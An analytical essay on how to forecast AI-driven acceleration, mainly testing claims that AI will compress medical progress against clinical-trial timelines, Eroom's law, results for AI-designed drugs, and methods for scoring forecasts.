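OpenAI already provides a partial test, because its staff also use AI heavily. It found only a small increase on a similar measure. If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of progress, the increase should have been larger. The two companies may measure progress differently, and Anthropic's internal models may be better at research. But if OpenAI's pace still hasn't risen after a year with equally good models, something particular to Anthropic probably explains the difference.

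An experiment inside a company would be more convincing than any trend. Anthropic could give randomly chosen research teams last year's model for a month and compare what they achieve with what the other teams achieve. METR ran a similar experiment with individual developers. This would measure how much the newer model helps a team, but the company would still have to work out how much compute limits its overall progress.

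Some public contests also record who made each improvement. One is a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In April 2026, METR published a note that sorts the advances in this competition into human and AI contributions. Such records can show whether AI finds improvements that people had missed, though methods that speed up training for a small model may not help with a large one.

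Discoveries outside the AI companies are a further check, because nobody designed them as a benchmark. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. But if ten times as many people start searching software for security flaws, they will find more flaws even if AI makes none of them better at it. A rising rate would be stronger evidence that AI is speeding up discovery if the number of people searching stayed the same, and if the new discoveries included solutions to problems that experts had tried and failed to solve.

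## Work out which parts of medicine AI can speed up

Mathematicians can often check a proof within weeks, but a new drug usually spends years in trials before anyone knows whether it works. A forecast for medicine therefore has to cover testing drugs as well as inventing them. The two best-known forecasts come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and runs the drug design company Isomorphic Labs.

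### What Amodei and Hassabis claim

Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone on tasks that last weeks, directs experiments through people or robots, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, his hunch was that it would take one to three more years. If it arrives in 2028, the 5 to 10 years will end between 2033 and 2038.

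The essay's argument is about discoveries rather than drugs. Amodei estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that a shortage of talent held such discoveries back more than the pace of experiments did. Most don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once, and he guesses that the rate would rise at least tenfold. He is open to a much larger gain over 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells and animals take time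 and some have to follow others.

Even if researchers found tools like CRISPR ten times as often, they would still have to turn each one into a treatment and test it. For the first CRISPR treatment, that took eleven years, from the 2012 paper that showed how to turn the bacterial system into an editing tool to approval in late 2023.

Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that an end to disease was "within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he says that designing one drug now takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that he hopes to cut the time "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". But ten years is roughly the time it takes to both design a drug and test it in people, while the months or weeks can refer only to the design. He was more careful later,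 in Stocktwits' *Google DeepMind Chief Eyes Radical AI-Powered Shift In Drug Discovery Speed*, where he speaks of cutting drug discovery to months.

His own company, Isomorphic Labs, is behind schedule. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that he moved its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. In November 2026 he declined to give a new date, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. A single company, which spent its first years building software, is weak evidence about the whole field, but the delay arose before any patient had taken one of its drugs.

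### From target to patient

The table shows the stages a drug goes through, from the first idea to its use. The sizes and lengths of the trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Step | What sets the pace | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the part of the body's machinery that the drug should act on | knowledge of what causes the disease | find patterns in genetic and patient data; propose experiments |
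| Molecule | making and testing compounds | predict which compounds will bind to the target and which will be toxic |
| Animal tests | months of waiting for effects and side effects | replace some tests with cell models or simulations |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, several months | finding a safe dose | suggest doses to try |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, several months to two years | recruitment; time for the disease to respond | pick patients who are likely to benefit |
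| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients, one to four years | recruitment; waiting for enough deaths, fractures or recoveries | choose hospitals, match patients, look for earlier signs of benefit |
| Review | regulators' questions and the company's answers | draft documents and check data |
| Manufacture | building and testing a production line | improve the process |
| Use | price, doctors' habits, transport, trust | comparatively little |

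AI has had its largest effect on how drug developers choose molecules. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes how Isomorphic's software estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target, so chemists make and test only the most promising compounds.

But a well-designed molecule is no use against the wrong target. In Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug developer Insitro, compares drugs to keys and targets to locks. Most drugs that fail in trials fit their lock well enough, but opening it doesn't cure the disease. AI may also help find better targets, but the decisive evidence for a target comes from patients. Companies also crowd around familiar targets. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes for each of the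 eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse.

### Speeding up one stage

Suppose a drug takes 4 years before trials, 7 years in trials and 1 year in review, 12 years in all. If AI reduced the first stage to nothing, the other two would still take 8 years, so the whole process would be 1.5 times as fast.

| Change | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
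|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 7 years | 1 year | 12 years | 1 |
| First stage takes no time | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Trials take half as long | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| First stage ten times as fast, trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Every stage ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 |

If AI made the whole 12-year process ten times faster, it would take 1.2 years. If regulators still took a year, companies would have to invent the drug and finish all its trials in ten weeks. *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, an August 2026 article from the Petrie-Flom Center, reports that Anthropic has unveiled a model that is supposed to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. Even if the model made everything before trials ten times faster, the total in this example would fall only from 12 years to 8.4.

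Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, expects a gain of about this size. He thinks AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about 8 within a decade, according to the Hindustan Times.

Adding up the lengths of the stages gives the total time only if each stage waits for the one before. In 2020 the makers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped their trial phases and started production before they had the results. Companies seldom do this because most drugs fail. Raising the success rate from one candidate in ten to eight in ten would cut the share of early factories that are wasted from nine in ten to two in ten. Better predictions of which drugs will work could therefore shorten the whole process, even if every stage took as long as before, by making it cheaper to start the next stage early.

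### Delay and output

The number of new drugs each year can rise even if each drug takes as long as before. That number is the number of candidates that enter trials each year times the share that succeed. In an invented country where 500 candidates enter trials each year and 10 per cent succeed, there are 50 new drugs a year. If AI doubles the success rate to 20 per cent, the country gets 100. If AI also doubles the number of candidates, it gets 200, with every trial still taking the same time.

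So proving that trials take seven years doesn't refute the claim that medicine will progress ten times as fast, because that claim is about output. Hassabis's stated aim for Isomorphic, a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year", is also about output.

Amodei's forecast has a deadline, however, and there the delay does matter. Let D be the years from the start of trials to approval, and suppose that powerful AI immediately multiplies the flow of successful candidates by m. For the first D years, approvals continue at the old rate, because those drugs were already in trials. After that they arrive m times as fast. After T years, patients have received

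D + m × (T − D)

years' worth of progress at the old rate. The table uses m = 10.

| Delay from start of trials to approval | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 years | 91 years |
| 3 years | 23 years | 73 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 55 years |
| 8 years | 5 years | 28 years |

With the 8-year delay from the earlier example, ten times as many good drugs would bring 28 years of progress in a decade, well short of Amodei's lower figure of 50. Reaching 50 would require a delay of at most about five and a half years. A 1-year delay would bring 91 years of progress, near the top of his range. His forecast for patients therefore depends on faster trials, though they need not become ten times faster.

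This calculation favours Amodei by treating every drug as independent of the others. But he expects AI researchers to need "a few tries" at each problem. If each try builds on patient results from the one before, three tries take 3 years with a one-year delay and 24 years with an eight-year delay, however many candidates are tested at once.

Trials also have limited capacity. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, so about 6 per cent pass all three. (Other estimates run from 8 to 10 per cent.) If the phases enrol 60, 300 and 1,650 people, an average candidate uses about 650 volunteers:

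60 + 0.70 × 300 + 0.23 × 1,650 ≈ 650

That comes to roughly 10,000 volunteers for each successful drug, so 200 new drugs a year would need two million volunteers. If every candidate succeeded, each drug would need only the 2,010 people in its own trials, and 200 drugs would need about 400,000. Raising the success rate would therefore reduce the strain on the trial system, but testing more candidates that are just as likely to fail would add to it. Amodei worries about this too, and predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

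### The case that trials will stay slow

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo argues that people confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. A hospital network takes as long to recruit 1,000 patients for a good drug as for a bad one. Patients' bodies also take time to process the drug, side effects take time to appear, and the regulator's requirements are often unclear.

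She is responding to a remark she attributes to Amodei, that trials might take one year. But in the podcast's official transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes this for the sake of argument. Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The figure is still close to his view, since in his 2024 essay he allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well.

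Osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, is Teslo's best evidence that good predictions aren't enough. Researchers can test drugs on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict the effect in people so well that 84 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 58 per cent across diseases. These are Teslo's figures, which are higher than the FDA's. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

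Slow trials can therefore reduce the number of new treatments as well as delay them, because investors avoid diseases that need long trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that private investment rises by 7 to 23 per cent when a treatment reaches the market a year sooner. If that effect compounds, reaching the market three years sooner would attract 23 to 86 per cent more investment.

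She also describes how the speed of trials limits how fast drug-design models can improve. Developers train most of today's models on data from cells and animals, which represent people imperfectly. To predict what will happen in patients, the models need detailed patient data, which companies get by running trials.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's article, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi also expect companies to press for shorter or smaller trials because discovery has become faster, which would shift the unresolved risk onto patients. They would judge whether a trial is needed by asking what it is supposed to find out. Laboratory tests can compare a near copy of an approved biological medicine with the original in such detail that a further trial of whether the copy works may add little. But they think nothing can replace a trial in patients for the first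 drug against an untested cause of Alzheimer's disease.

### Stronger drugs need fewer patients

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

The statistics support him. Suppose half of the patients with some cancer die within a year on the standard treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

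n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who die with the old and the new treatment.

| Deaths within a year on the new drug | Improvement | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 40% | 10 points | about 385 |
| 30% | 20 points | about 90 |
| 10% | 40 points | about 17 |

The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them takes much less time. But every trial in the table still needs a year of follow-up, unless the effect is so large that the researchers can stop early.

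Strong effects would shorten trials even in osteoporosis. If one untreated woman in 50 had a fracture each year, a one-year trial of 1,000 women could show that a perfect drug works, with about ten fractures in the untreated half and none in the treated half. But doctors already have drugs that prevent some fractures, and they would compare a new drug with those, so the difference between the groups would be smaller.

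Small trials also miss rare harms. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Doctors may accept that uncertainty in a drug for a fatal cancer and keep watching patients after approval, but they probably shouldn't accept it in a pill that millions of healthy people would take.

### Early markers, simulations and new rules

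Trials can also measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as a blood value or bone density that changes sooner than survival does and predicts how patients will fare. In the study Teslo cites, the FDA accepted surrogates for about 92 per cent of approvals in blood cancers but only about half of those in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted more than twice as much private research money.

AI can search old trials for markers, but somebody has to show that a change in the marker brings a change in health. This took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis. According to Teslo, it was slow because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for a marker that every competitor could use, and the regulatory route was long and opaque, not because of the science. A reader commenting on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press warns of the opposite failure, in which companies advertise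 drugs that improve a marker but do nothing for patients.

Another reader objects that Teslo underestimates what Amodei has in mind. A system smarter than any scientist might build simulations or lab-grown organs that give results 100 times faster than trials and predict the outcome in humans with 99 per cent certainty. Trials could then be short and serve only to confirm the predictions. That follows if the predictions are that reliable, but regulators would need many finished trials to know that they are.

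Hassabis has suggested how regulators might be persuaded. In Hvylya's *Hassabis outlines a two step strategy for AI to transform drug discovery*, he expects the real change once "maybe a dozen or so" AI drugs have passed the whole process. Regulators could then compare the models' predictions with the results, drop some animal tests and speed up dosing trials. If 12 AI-designed drugs entered trials and all succeeded, regulators could be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate was above 78 per cent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. That would be much better than today's rate, though still far from 99 per cent. But if the 12 successes came from 120 attempts, AI would have done no better than companies do now, so regulators would need to count the failures too. No AI-designed drug had won approval by November 2026.

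Rules can change faster than biology. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there start treating patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plan first. This probably saves months in a process that takes many years. But phase 1 trials supply the human data needed to build better models, so starting them sooner would speed up learning more than it would speed up any one drug.

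### Infections, cancer and ageing

The replies are strongest for infectious disease. A good vaccine prevents most cases, and during an epidemic enough unvaccinated people fall ill within months to show the difference. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. Antibody levels can serve as an early marker once trials have linked them to protection. Companies and regulators can also overlap their work when they want to, as they did during the pandemic. Vaccines against rare infections are harder to test, because few people catch the disease whether or not they are vaccinated.

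After approval, medicines against infections still have to reach people. Amodei pointed out on the podcast that getting Covid vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. His forecast of reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infections is plausible as a claim about what medicine could do, but eradicating those infections would probably take much longer.

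How much AI can speed up cancer treatment depends on the stage of the disease. Patients with advanced cancer often die within a year or two, so a small trial would quickly show if a drug cured most of them. Doctors can also see tumours shrink within weeks, though shrinkage doesn't always mean longer life. Amodei is perhaps even more excited about drugs that destroy cancer very early. Most people who took one would not have become seriously ill for years, so a trial would need many participants and a long wait, or a marker that doctors trust. Cancer is also many diseases with different targets, so producing many drugs each year would be particularly valuable.

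Amodei thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more. In support, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13) and take about 148 years to fall by 95 per cent. His cancer forecast therefore requires more progress than the compressed century he describes, unless progress would have sped up without AI.

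Ageing is the hardest case, though Teslo goes too far when she says that proving an effect on mortality would take decades. Suppose 6 per cent of a group of people in their seventies would normally die within two years. A two-year trial of a drug that immediately halved their risk would need about 750 people in each group. A drug that only slows ageing would be much harder to test. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug stretched that doubling time to 16 years, deaths over the first two years would fall only from 6 per cent to about 5.7 per cent, and researchers would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect the difference. They could follow fewer people for longer, but the result might arrive after Amodei's deadline.

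Amodei recognises the problem and guesses that reliable markers of ageing matter most, because they would let researchers test many drugs quickly. But such a marker would have to predict who lives longer after taking a drug. Stored blood from people whose lifespans are known can show which markers go with a long life, but not whether a drug that improves the marker also extends life. To learn that, researchers need at least one treatment that works and a trial long enough to show it. Simulations of ageing need the same evidence, and regulatory reform can't supply it. Amodei's suggestion that human lifespans could double to 150 is therefore the least supported part of his forecast, even if AI multiplies the number of discoveries tenfold.

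## Compare the medical forecast with the record of drug development

Since 1950, drug companies have adopted several technologies that made parts of their research hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, yet the cost of developing a new drug has risen. Anyone who expects AI to do better has to explain why those earlier gains didn't lower that cost.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated how many new drugs the FDA approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending. That number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, falling about a hundredfold in total. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

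Over part of the same period, by their count, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. Companies brought out 20 to 30 new drugs a year, about as many as before, but spent far more on each.

The 2012 paper proposes four causes. A new drug has to beat all the good drugs that already exist. Regulators add safety requirements after each scandal and seldom remove any. Companies with large profits hired more people and started more projects without much evidence that this helped. Companies also put too much faith in testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins, and moved away from older methods that relied more on animals and patients.

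Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives most weight to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug's price often falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the drug works as well as before. Cheap generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 per cent today. A new antidepressant would have to compete with them, so companies turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research had seldom succeeded.

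### Why better predictions beat more tests

Those diseases also lack good laboratory tests. Drugs that cure bacterial infections in animals usually work in people, but animal models of Alzheimer's disease are a much poorer guide. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that this explains much of the decline. It defines a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of compounds would match the ranking from trials in patients, and measures it with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

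Their model treats the laboratory score and the result in patients as two normally distributed quantities with that correlation. Suppose that one compound in 100 would work in patients and a company takes only the highest scorers into trials. The table, calculated from their model, shows what share of the compounds in trials would work.

| Correlation with results in patients | Top 1 in 1,000 compounds | Top 1 in 10,000 compounds |
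|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

Scannell and Bosley find that, across much of the range they examined, improving a test's correlation by 0.1 raises the success rate more than testing ten times as many compounds. Many researchers would dismiss a difference that small as noise. At a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14 to 21 per cent, while improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23 per cent. With the poorest test, ten times as many compounds add about one percentage point.

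An AI system that only proposes more molecules moves a company to the right in this table. If the system also better predicts what will happen in patients, the company moves down too, which is worth much more when the existing tests are poor.

Scannell doubts that AI will make that second improvement soon, because it would have to learn from data that the poor tests produced. He also thinks companies have little reason to pay for better tests, because competitors can use the mechanisms the tests reveal for free, much as they can with the early markers that Teslo describes. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate, and cheaper molecules could make this problem worse.

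### What happened after 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010, two years before the paper that named it appeared, and yearly approvals have roughly doubled since then. Charles River, which does laboratory work for drug makers, quotes FDA figures of 20 new drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025.

Drug development costs kept rising, but more slowly than Eroom's law implied. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the largest companies' average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at 1.19 billion dollars in 2010 and 2.67 billion in 2025. That is a 2.2-fold increase before adjusting for inflation, while Eroom's law implied a 3.2-fold increase after adjusting for it.

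It is less clear that the industry has become more productive. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers 200 companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, finds that efficiency stabilised but finds no lasting turnaround, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late-stage trials. Deloitte estimates that the return on research spending recovered from 1.2 per cent in 2022 to 7.0 per cent in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 return would have been 2.9 per cent.

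Some of the extra approvals are for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Genetic tests show which patients share the same fault, and researchers can then build laboratory models that predict fairly well. Scannell takes this as support for his theory. It also gives Amodei's supporters some encouragement, since a new scientific tool led to more drugs once it improved predictions. But fewer patients can use each of these drugs, so twice as many approvals brought less than twice the benefit.

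The forecast of a tenfold speed-up implies much more than this. Ten times the 2025 figure would be 460 new drugs a year. If companies reached that number without spending more on research than they do now, they would reverse 30 years of decline under Eroom's law.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count, searching the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and finding 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the raw numbers behind their success rates. The intervals in the table are calculated from those numbers, and the last column uses the FDA's figures for all drugs.

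| | AI drugs that succeeded | Rate | 95% interval | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 33% |

Both intervals include the ordinary rate, though only just in phase 1. AI's advantage in phase 1 looks larger against other historical estimates, which range from 40 to 65 per cent. If the new rates are accurate, they would raise a drug's chance of passing both phases from 23 to 35 per cent. The same number of candidates would then produce about 50 per cent more drugs, provided the phase 3 success rate stayed the same.

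Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and phase 2 mostly tests the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the figures as evidence that AI makes good molecules but can't yet identify which targets matter.

Even the phase 1 rate may make AI look better than it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites the argument that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The 75 compounds also include old drugs for which AI found a new use, many of which will have already passed a safety trial. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that the companies themselves supply much of the data, and that they use "AI-discovered" whether AI helped with one step or drove the entire project.

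These results run only to the end of 2023, and reviews published in 2026 still rely on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, from 2025, concludes that AI drugs move through trials at about the same rate as other drugs. There is also no sign yet of a large increase in the number of candidates. Fierce Pharma's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that 22,940 drugs were in development worldwide at the start of 2026, and that the total has probably been flat since 2024. The candidates could still be getting better while their number stays flat.

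### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from the biotech company Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing harder and harder. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how one AI program identified the protein TNIK as a target and another generated and refined a molecule to block it. According to the leader of the phase 3 trial, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that going from target to finished molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. Phase 1 began in 2021.

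The next trial, a phase 2a study, mainly tested safety and enrolled 71 patients in China. The researchers assigned them to placebo or one of three dosing schedules, about 18 to a group, and followed them for 12 weeks. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

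The difference of 119 millilitres is encouraging but uncertain. If changes in capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, a comparison of two groups of 18 has a margin of error of about 130 millilitres, so chance could explain the whole difference. With 160 patients in each group and the same spread, the margin would be about 44 millilitres.

Phase 3 is roughly that size. It is meant to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, give them the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. The trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions".

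On that schedule, rentosertib would reach patients in late 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after its first human trial and about ten years after the search for a target began. With four to five years of conventional discovery, the whole process would have taken about 13 years. AI would have made it about 1.3 times as fast, even though it made discovery roughly three times as fast. But Insilico did that discovery work before 2021, with far weaker AI than companies have now.

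### Approvals and failures

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the AI drug closest to FDA approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that it had beaten a rival already on the market. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

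Zasocitinib and its rival block the same protein, so the result is good evidence that software can help design a better molecule for a proven target, but not that AI can find new targets. People also disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reported in September 2026 that China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate Covid-19 that AI helped to find. Its developers took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials. They first used a chemical method to narrow 49 billion compounds to more than 100. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active. AI later helped to improve the molecule. But trials of Covid drugs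 can be short regardless of how the drugs are found.

Other AI drugs have failed. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported that REC-994, its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, had limited efficacy. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994 alongside a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that type of drug didn't work well.

Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo had also designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its developers abandoned it after phase 1, although it appeared safe. If we judged it by safety alone, we would count it as a success, even though no patient will ever benefit from it.

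### Which measurements would show a speed-up first

None of these drugs shows what the AI of 2026 can do for medicine. Suppose a company started looking for a target in January 2026 and had a molecule ready for trials 18 months later. Even if trials and review together took only five years, patients couldn't get the drug before the middle of 2032. The shortage of approved AI drugs in 2026 is hardly evidence against Amodei's forecast. Faster discovery is only weak evidence for it, because discovery also sped up while Eroom's law held.

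Deloitte notes that every edition of its yearly report since 2010 named a technology likely to solve low productivity, and that each technology took longer to help than optimists had expected. It considers AI more capable than those earlier technologies, but wants to judge it by development time and cost and by the phase 3 failure rate.

Other measurements would give an answer earlier. The dates below assume that discovery with 2026 models takes about 18 months and trials then run at normal speed.

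| Measurement | When it could first tell us something | What an improvement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of trial results, published before the trials end | 2027, using trials already under way | AI has better predictive validity than existing laboratory tests |
| New candidates entering phase 1 each year | 2027–2028 | discovery is producing more drugs to test |
| Phase 2 success rate for new targets | 2029–2030 | AI can tell which targets matter |
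| Time from first patient to approval | early 2030s | trials themselves have become faster |
| New drugs per year and the number of patients they help | early to mid-2030s | the gains have reached patients |

Publishing predictions is the quickest of these tests and among the cheapest. A company could have its model rank 50 drugs now in phase 2 by their chance of success, publish the ranking, and compare it with the trial results when they come in. Using trials that have already finished would be a weaker test, because their results may have been in the model's training data.

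The phase 2 success rate matters most for the claim that AI understands disease better. About 16 finished trials would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from the usual 33 per cent to 66. Detecting a rise to 50 per cent would take about 60 trials, and Jayatunga and colleagues had ten. The companies would have to decide in advance which drugs count as AI-designed.

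## Combine the methods into a forecast that can be scored

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, made two kinds of forecast in November 2026. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that six months later a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. "Reasonable" could mean 5 per cent or 50, so nobody can score the first forecast. Readers can score the one-in-three forecast in November 2027, provided that companies haven't slowed down and people agree on what counts as superintelligence.

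### What each method is good for

Extending a trend works best when forecasting only months ahead. Companies have already bought many of the chips for next spring's models, so there is little time for anything to change the trend.

Someone who expects growth to fade, but doesn't know when, can use a damped trend. If the logarithm of a quantity has been growing by b a month, a plain trend adds b·h over the next h months. A damped trend adds

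b·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where φ is slightly below 1. With φ = 0.95, the next 13 months bring only as much growth as nine months used to, and all future months together bring as much as 19 used to. In the competitions organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, which test methods on thousands of business and economic series, damped trends have been hard to beat. They would have done badly on AI so far. An exponential through GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already predicts too short a horizon for late 2025, and damping would have made the error larger.

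Over several years, the inputs to AI progress may change, so forecasters need a model of what causes that progress. Such a model can predict a bend in the curve that isn't in the past data, for example if spending on chips slows. But it needs values for quantities that nobody has measured well, and changing one of those values can move the predicted dates by a decade.

Panels of people can weigh considerations that no model includes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study with the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, put the same questions to eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It produced the estimates of 20 per cent (experts) and 8 per cent (superforecasters) for the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018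 to 2024.

The study then asked what they would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that last a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would manage such projects. If the two superforecaster medians belonged to one person, she could give AI at most a 44 per cent chance of managing them, since 18 per cent of anything larger would exceed her overall 8 per cent. (Medians from a group don't have to fit together like this.)

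The two groups did not converge on the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the experts' was above 18 per cent. The gap remained under the assumption that AI progress had tripled in speed. The exact medians mean little, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

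Prediction platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from many more people and update them daily, but the forecasts depend on how each question is worded. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* give no probabilities, but they are useful for working out the order in which events would have to happen. Sarma and colleagues compare such scenarios to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible and dangerous event without agreeing on how likely it is.

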